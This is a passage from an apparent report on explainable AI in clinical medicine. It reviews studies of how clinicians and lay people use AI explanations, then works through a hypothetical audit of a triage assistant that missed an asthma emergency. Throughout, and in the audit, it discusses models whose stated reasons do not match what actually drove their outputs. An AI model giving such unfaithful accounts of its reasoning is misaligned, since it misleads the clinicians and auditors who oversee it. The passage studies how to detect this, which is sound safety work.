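An explanation has served its purpose for a doctor if the doctor makes the right decision about the patient, but someone checking the explanation has to judge whether it is faithful to the model. Knowing the right diagnosis is not enough to judge that.

Suppose a model sends the asthma patient to the emergency department because her record contains the word "inhaler", but its explanation is that she is breathing dangerously fast. The explanation would help a doctor because it points to a real danger, but it gives the wrong reason for the model's advice. Now suppose the model's advice is to wait, and its explanation is that her brother's remark made it discount her breathing rate. If the remark did have that effect, a checker should accept the explanation, even though a doctor should reject the advice.

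Medical knowledge helps doctors use an AI system's explanation more than it helps them check whether the explanation is true. They can compare the stated reasons with the patient, but a true explanation of a mistake will often describe bad medical reasoning, and a false one may be medically sound. Readers who accept whatever makes medical sense will therefore tend to reject the explanations needed to investigate errors.

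### A model biased on purpose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians could catch a model that relied on the wrong evidence. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw the AI's ratings with explanations, and 231 saw the ratings alone.

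University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points when its output was explained with heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. The researchers also showed the clinicians models they had deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover.

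These heat maps were broadly accurate about the model and pointed to its fault. But a clinician had to work out that the coloured bones meant the model was using bone density, that bone density indicated age, and that the model was therefore hardly using the lungs. The study measured only diagnoses, so it does not show where clinicians went wrong. Some may have noticed the coloured bones and followed the advice anyway. Asking clinicians what the model was relying on would have tested directly whether they could check its reasoning. The result is still a problem for regulators, since the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

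### Lay people judging moles

The largest recent experiments used written explanations as well as heat maps. *Nature Medicine* published them on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the methods and statistical tests.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image classifier's verdict was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. All four groups saw the verdict and the classifier's confidence. One group also saw a heat map, another saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and a third saw a written explanation.

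The vision-language model GPT-4V wrote these explanations. It received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, with an instruction to explain that diagnosis. It had no access to the classifier's activations, so its text could match the classifier's actual reasons only by luck. In one case the classifier misclassified an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

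AI assistance raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change for each format, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) emphasises that written explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Neither difference from the plain verdict was statistically significant (p = 0.183 when the AI was right and 0.108 when it was wrong), nor was the difference in overall improvement (p = 0.102). But the AI's effect differed between right and wrong verdicts by 34.5 points with written explanations and by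 23.2 points without any, and this 11.3-point gap was significant (p = 0.032). There is decent evidence that the text made people follow the classifier more, and weaker evidence about how much it helped or harmed them in either case.

Whether that extra deference pays depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the plain verdict, written explanations added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the text helps on average when

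4.8a > 6.5(1 − a),

which means when a is above about 0.58. The classifier was right in 83 percent of cases, so the text came out ahead. The calculation assumes that people would defer just as much to a less accurate model. It also explains how an explanation can improve average accuracy while telling its readers nothing about which verdicts to trust.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for informativeness and for correctness, which meant fitting the photograph, but nobody rated whether the explanations fitted the classifier. Xu and colleagues generated all the explanations in a single pass and sorted them by quality afterwards, although Digital Health Insights calls the poor ones intentional. When the AI was right, poor written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than poor heat maps and 9 points more than poorly chosen similar images.

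### Doctors judging skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, mostly of four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less well on dark skin. The AI was right about 79 percent of the time. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5 percent of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they had its help.

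Zewe writes in the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Accuracy rose most in that group, by 25.8 points compared with 17.7 for written explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.268). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.

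When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2.1 points across the formats, and none of these changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them. This may be true, but the doctors' accuracy was already low, so it could not have fallen much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing the score. Counting how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

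The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the doctors' task, which is a fairer comparison than the one with lay people. The students were more often "deferential" than the doctors (p = 0.037), meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this measure partly reflects accuracy. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 78 percent chance (0.885²) of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and could count as deferential for that reason alone.

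Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before making their own judgment. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the verdict came first, which Columbia DBMI describes as a weak point in their resistance. Each of the eight conditions had about 19 doctors, so the difference amounts to three or four people. Among lay people, the corresponding increase averaged 8.4 points and was not significant. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

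Written explanations had one clear benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.494, compared with 0.084, p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened this match for lay people.

Other experiments have found that explanations help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 points compared with using AI without explanations.

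### Which format helps radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared ways of presenting advice from a language model that both makes the diagnosis and explains it. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

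Radiologists who read a chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = 0.040). Seeing a single diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points over working alone, and seeing a list improved it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Part of the chain of thought's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The chain of thought still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this analysis excludes the cases where the advice mattered most.

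They also propose that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, but their own figures give little support to this. The table shows how often the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's first choice.

| Format of the advice | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
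| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about equally often whether it gave a chain of thought or a single diagnosis. They accepted them less often with a chain of thought than with a list of diagnoses (30.4 versus 80.0 percent), but these rates cover different sets of patients because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in more cases when it wrote a list. The 30.4 percent rate is also based on only four patients.

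The middle column is more relevant to auditing. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through incorrect reasoning, 94 percent of the answers from radiologists who read that reasoning agreed with the diagnosis. That is sensible when treating a patient, since a radiologist can recognise a correct diagnosis whatever the argument for it. But it also means that agreement with the advice is almost no evidence of whether the reader examined the reasons. The study counted an explanation as correct if its medical content was right. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, in which case they are of little use for verifying its reasoning.

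### The "false hope" argument

Some researchers think that medicine should not rely on explanations of individual decisions. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current methods were unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when doctors use them for individual patients. It recommended that developers instead validate their models thoroughly by measuring their performance on new patients and in different hospitals. Marzyeh Ghassemi later worked on the dermatology experiments, which fit her argument well.

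According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), her group's central point is that explanations can be useful for studying a model in general, but a user often cannot tell whether the explanation of one decision is sensible, and falls back on intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights a kidney, the model may have responded to something else in the same area, such as the texture of the image. The doctor sees a kidney there and assumes the model had the reason a doctor would have had.

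Another argument is that medicine already accepts some treatments, including widely used drugs, because trials showed that they work, even though their mechanism is unknown. If a model has passed equally good trials, demanding an explanation could lead hospitals to choose a more transparent model that misses more diagnoses.

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace validation, but they argue that hospitals can use both. They point out that the gap in the kidney example is mostly a problem for images, whose individual pixels have no meaning. An entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it should have affected the system's output. They also question the comparison with drugs, noting that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail.

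Validation measures how often a model fails, but it doesn't explain why the model failed a particular patient. Two triage models could each miss 10 of 200 emergencies, giving both a sensitivity of 95 percent. One might miss borderline cases of many kinds, while the other misses patients whose relatives play down the symptoms. Only the second has a fault that a hospital could work around by removing relatives' remarks from the record. Validation could reveal this difference if someone thought to test those patients separately, and an explanation of a single miss might prompt them to do so.

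This reply shows that explanations are needed, but not that current ones meet the need. Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, at least for a doctor who has a minute to read a heat map or a paragraph. Their argument is weaker for an investigation after the event, because an investigator can test whether the brother's remark mattered by deleting it and running the model again, rather than relying on intuition.

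### Few studies have tested checking

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published since 2019 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. The review covers whether clinicians understood the explanations, trusted them, preferred them, could act on them and made better decisions with them. These outcomes do not include whether clinicians could tell if an explanation was true of the model. They also describe this research as "methodologically fragile".

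Ud Din and colleagues found that heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of an AI system than their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on examples or named concepts were linked to improvements in both. A favourable opinion is poor evidence of truth, and this also applies to the ratings that physicians and lay people gave the chatbots' replies in the study by Afolabi and colleagues.

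*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment in which clinicians saw false explanations of a model's recommended insulin doses. The researchers took the model's explanations, which listed how much each fact about the patient had contributed to the dose, and shuffled the facts and contributions. They showed the results to clinicians for 10 cases without telling them that the explanations were false. This is close to the design needed to study whether clinicians can detect false explanations, but the researchers measured doses and confidence, not whether anyone noticed the errors. Experts had also removed any shuffled item that matched a plausible clinical scenario, so the false explanations were medically implausible, and a clinician could have rejected them without knowing anything about the model.

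Clinicians have worked even less with explanations drawn from activations. In the clinical studies described earlier, language models did most of the labelling of features and most of the judging of texts from natural language autoencoders. Researchers have largely not tested whether doctors can spot a wrongly labelled feature or a false sentence in a translated activation.

Like a test of introspection, a proper test of checking would need errors with known causes. Clinicians would read one explanation of each error, sometimes the true one and sometimes a false one that was just as plausible medically, and judge which kind it was. Suppose they accepted 80 percent of the true explanations and 70 percent of the false ones. If half of all the explanations were true, an accepted one would be true with a probability of

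0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.53,

so their approval would be worth almost nothing. A second group could read the same explanations along with the results of deleting the cited evidence from the record. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the checking clinicians can do by reading, and how much depends on experiments.

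## How one clinical error could be audited

An audit of a single missed emergency would combine most of the methods described so far. The case below gives the invented asthma patient a fuller history, and all its results are hypothetical.

A hospital's triage assistant, built on an open-weight language model, reads patients' messages and advises them how soon to seek care. A 24-year-old patient writes that her inhaler has stopped helping. She counts 30 breaths a minute, and her watch shows a pulse of 125. Either reading marks a severe asthma attack in an adult. She can still speak in full sentences and has no fever, and her brother adds that she always makes a fuss. The assistant tells her to book an appointment for the next day. That night, an ambulance takes her to intensive care.

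### Preserving and reproducing the error

The hospital first saves the full reply and everything that could have affected the advice in it: the message, the instructions that the supplier placed before the message, any documents the system looked up, the model version, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. It also computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Another team can then confirm that it is testing the same model on the same message.

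The hospital can recompute the activations from the saved model and message, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so it doesn't need to save them, which would take a lot of space. If the model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a 1,000-token message produces about 131 million numbers (32 × 4,096 × 1,000), which take up 262 megabytes at two bytes each. The hospital does need the original version of the model, because auditing a different version could only explain that version's errors.

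The auditors then run the message 50 times with the original settings, and the assistant advises waiting in 41 runs. If it had never advised waiting, they would suspect that the record was incomplete or that the original advice was a rare error. A model that makes an error 6 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of avoiding it in 50 runs.

### Confirming that the advice was wrong

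Three emergency doctors read the message exactly as the assistant received it. They aren't told what the assistant advised or what happened to the patient, because knowing the outcome would make the danger look more obvious than it was. All three would have sent her to the emergency department at once.

The doctors then read the assistant's full reply to check whether a scoring program had missed a warning, such as an instruction to call an ambulance if the inhaler didn't help. If they had found such a warning or thought that waiting was reasonable, the audit would have ended here because there would have been no model error to explain.

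### From stated reasons to experiments

In its reply, the assistant justified its advice by saying that the patient could speak in full sentences and had no fever. The auditors ask for 20 more explanations, one of which mentions the brother's remark. The auditors treat all these reasons as hypotheses and add some that the model never gave, such as the supplier's instruction to avoid unnecessary emergency visits. They write down what each hypothesis predicts before testing any of them.

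Next, they change the input and run each version 50 times.

| Change to the input | Runs that advise waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 41 of 50 |
| Both findings cited by the assistant deleted | 38 of 50 |
| A sentence about her job deleted | 42 of 50 |
| The brother's remark deleted | 9 of 50 |
| The remark replaced by "Her brother is with her" | 10 of 50 |
| The supplier's instruction deleted | 12 of 50 |
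| Both the remark and the instruction deleted | 7 of 50 |

The findings the assistant cited had little effect, so the auditors reject its explanation. They would also have ruled out the brother's remark as the cause if deleting it had made no more difference than deleting the sentence about her job. Three differently worded reassurances produce nearly as many errors as the original, so the exact wording isn't the cause.

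The remark had a larger effect when the instruction was present, adding 32 wrong runs (41 − 9) compared with 5 (12 − 7) without the instruction. An audit that tested only the patient's message would have found the remark but missed the instruction, which the supplier could easily reword.

### Reading and changing the activations

These experiments show that the remark changed the advice, but not how. The remark may have lowered the model's internal estimate of the attack's severity, or it may have left that estimate unchanged but reduced its influence on the advice.

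The auditors train a probe on other asthma patients to distinguish severe attacks from mild ones. They check that it works on new patients and outperforms a classifier given only the words. Just before the advice begins, the probe's reading averages 2.0 for severe attacks that the model handles correctly and −1.0 for mild ones. For this patient, it is 0.6 with the remark and 1.9 without it.

If the reading had stayed at 1.9, the auditors would have rejected the idea that the remark lowered the estimate. The drop supports that idea, but the model might not use what the probe reads.

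The auditors therefore leave the remark in the message and raise the reading back to 1.9, a level that occurs in real patients. The assistant then wrongly advises waiting in 14 of 50 runs, down from 41. This reduction of 27 is 84 percent of the 32-run reduction from deleting the remark. In the reverse test, the auditors delete the remark but lower the reading to 0.6, and the number of wrong runs rises from 9 to 34.

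To check this result, the auditors make changes of the same size along 99 control directions, some random and some tied to unrelated facts such as the patient's age. None reduces the number of wrong runs below 35. If the chosen direction were no better than the controls, it would come first by luck only 1 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if there were nine controls.

The auditors also make the same change for 50 patients with minor complaints unrelated to asthma, and the advice changes for only one. If most of these patients had been sent to the emergency department, the direction would represent urgency in general, and the label "severity of the attack" would be wrong. If either control had failed, the auditors would have to drop their claim about the model's internal estimate, but the finding that the remark changed the advice would still hold.

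### Predicting other misses

An explanation that fits one patient may not apply to others, so the auditors test it on 200 unused records of severe asthma attacks. They predict that the assistant will miss a larger share of the patients whose records contain a reassuring remark than of those whose records don't.

| | Missed | Caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring remark | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| No such remark | 14 | 126 | 140 |

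The assistant misses 55 percent of the patients whose records include a relative's reassuring remark and 10 percent of the others. Relatives may be more reassuring when an attack looks milder, so milder attacks could explain the difference. The auditors therefore delete the remarks from the 60 records that contain them and run those records again. The misses fall from 33 to 8. The remarks account for about 25 of the assistant's 47 misses, and the rest need a different explanation.

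If deleting the remarks hadn't reduced the misses, the explanation might still have been true of the first patient, but it would not have helped the hospital protect other patients. The auditors also test similar remarks in 40 heart attack records. The assistant misses four patients when the remarks are included and three when they are left out, so the auditors limit their claim to asthma.

Before the supplier rewords its instruction, the hospital should also test the new wording for false alarms on patients who don't need emergency care.

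### Review by clinicians and a second team

Clinicians can check whether the experiments made medical sense. If the brother had written that her attacks usually pass within an hour, deleting his remark would have removed relevant history along with the reassurance. The change in advice might then have been medically sound. It matters less whether they find the explanation convincing, because people tend to trust explanations that sound medically plausible.

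A second technical team receives the saved record and the patient data, but not the first team's conclusion. Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 showed that competent analysts can derive quite different circuits from the same model, so the second team should try to reproduce the experimental results with its own probe and interventions. It should also look for a rival explanation that better predicts the misses in new patients. If its probe shows no drop when the remark is present, or if a rival explanation predicts the misses better, the first team has to withdraw or narrow its explanation.

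### What an auditor can do at each level of access

Many hospitals use models that run on a supplier's computers, and can see only what they send and what comes back.

| Task | Output access only | Open weights | Closed model, with the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the error | Until the supplier changes the model | As long as the hospital keeps a copy | As long as the developer keeps the old version |
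| Change the patient's message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change hidden instructions | No | Yes, if the hospital runs the system | Yes |
| Read and change activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Test predictions on new patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the hospital could see only the assistant's outputs, it could show that the remark caused the error and that similar remarks cause others. It could also protect patients by removing relatives' remarks before the messages reach the assistant. But it would not learn about the hidden instruction or the lowered estimate of severity. Running the same message through an open-weight model would not reveal either one, because the result would describe a different model.

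A developer can go further than a hospital that has only a model's open weights, because the developer can search the training data. Anthropic did this when it investigated why Claude answered English messages in other languages. But a developer has an interest in what an audit finds, so the hospital could send it the planned tests and written predictions in advance, and ask for a second team to repeat the most important tests.

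In 2019, the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers traced this disparity to the choice of training target without needing activations. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. An examination of activations alone could easily have missed this cause.

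### VeriLLMed, a debugging tool that needs only outputs

In *VeriLLMed*, Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that helps developers find patterns in a medical model's errors. They tested it with GPT-5-mini on 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA. The model answered each question and wrote out its reasoning as a chain of symptoms and diseases.

VeriLLMed compares these chains with a knowledge graph, a database of links between medical concepts. The part of the graph it uses covers 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms. The tool finds the shortest paths from the findings in the question to the right diagnosis, and a language model removes the paths that don't fit the case. VeriLLMed then looks for three kinds of error:

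- A missing error is a concept that the model left out, and that the graph connects to the right diagnosis but not to the model's wrong one.
- A relation error is a step between two concepts that the graph doesn't connect.
- A branch error is a step from a concept that can lead to the right diagnosis to one that can't.

In one trial, a developer noticed that the model's reasoning often left out fever when it wrongly diagnosed an infection. He added a few worked examples of feverish patients with noninfectious diseases to the prompt. This corrected all eight errors of that kind and raised accuracy from 81.5 to 84.3 percent. In another trial, examples about itching raised accuracy to 85.5 percent.

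The first gain amounts to about 15 of the 530 questions, so roughly half of it came from questions outside the pattern the developer had found. In both trials, Xiang and colleagues did not compare the chosen examples with unrelated ones or report how much accuracy varies between identical runs. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to chance or to having any examples at all. They acknowledge that the trials were not controlled studies of effectiveness.

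The tool counts fever as missing only if the graph has no path from fever to the infection the model chose. But many infections cause fever, so some of these errors may come from gaps in the graph.

Six AI researchers and students who had not helped design the tool each tried it for about half an hour and liked it. None of these trials or interviews tested whether VeriLLMed finds the true causes of errors. The tool checks whether the model's stated reasoning is medically sound, not whether it is faithful. For the asthma patient, it might flag that the reasoning left out her breathing rate, which would be a useful lead. It would not identify the brother's remark, because the graph it searches contains only diseases and symptoms.

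### A proposed framework for the NHS

The NHS already requires safety documents for health software, under standard DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. The documents include a hazard log, which lists known dangers and the measures against them, and a safety case, which contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard includes instructions for documenting how an AI system reaches its outputs.

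*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five points: when identifying hazards, validating the system, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks and monitoring it after release. Gigiu is an independent researcher and nurse, and the framework is not NHS policy.

The paper illustrates its framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. An analysis of which inputs influence the system shows that it gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard, retrain the system and check that the balance has improved. Nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service, and Gigiu describes building a prototype model as the next step. The example therefore shows where the evidence would fit in the framework, but not whether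 collecting it would prevent errors.

Gigiu's most useful recommendations for an audit are to keep every version of the prompts and safety rules, and to link each explanation to a hash of the model or data that produced it. The hospital in the asthma case would need those records to reproduce the error.

The framework's standard of evidence is weaker. For language models, it allows summaries of the chain of thought and displays of which words received attention. It also counts explanations that match clinical reasoning as support for the system's validity, although they may not reflect how the system reached its output. Gigiu says that explanations should only supplement other safety tests. The framework would be stronger if the hazard log also recorded the results of deleting the cited evidence, the control experiments, and the explanations that the auditors rejected.

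### What the rules require

EU and US rules on explanation mostly concern the role an AI system played in a decision, or the basis for its recommendation. A hospital can often describe both without knowing what happened inside the model.

The EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 86* webpage, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the asthma case, the hospital could probably comply by listing the findings the assistant had cited and stating that it had rated her message as non-urgent and that no nurse had reviewed the advice.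 The hospital would not have to find out whether those findings had influenced the model.

This right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emergency triage, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* webpage gives examples such as software that prioritises patients in an emergency department and chatbots that assess the urgency of mental health crises. An AI system that reads X-rays can also be high-risk, but usually because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk for that reason alone. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's non-binding draft guidance, a triage tool that is also a medical device has to meet both sets of requirements.

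Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the systems can disregard or override that output. Under Article 26, organisations must keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help the hospital preserve the record, but the Act does not require them to contain activations.

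Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules that define which systems are high-risk. Patients therefore probably can't rely on it until December 2027.

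Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, covering quality management, has appeared so far.

The amended Act could also make it easier to get a developer's help. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its underlying model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A hospital that only uses the system is not a party to that agreement, so it would need to negotiate access for audits in its own contract.

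The AI Act's duties for medical devices may shrink further. The Commission can limit some of them where device law already gives equal protection. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German testing association TÜV-Verband warns that a planned reform of device law could take medical devices out of the Act.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a computer makes on its own. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that this excludes most clinical AI, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Human oversight meant to protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. The research programme AlgoSoc argues that where the GDPR does give a right to explanation, that right takes precedence over Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

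That oversight may not protect patients well either. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon argues that busy clinicians cannot reliably detect the errors of complex systems, and that relying on their review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. A tool that lists the patient's findings and cites a relevant guideline might meet the review condition even if neither influenced its output. A clinician could use that list to check whether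 the recommendation suits the patient, but an auditor would still have to run experiments to find out what produced the recommendation.
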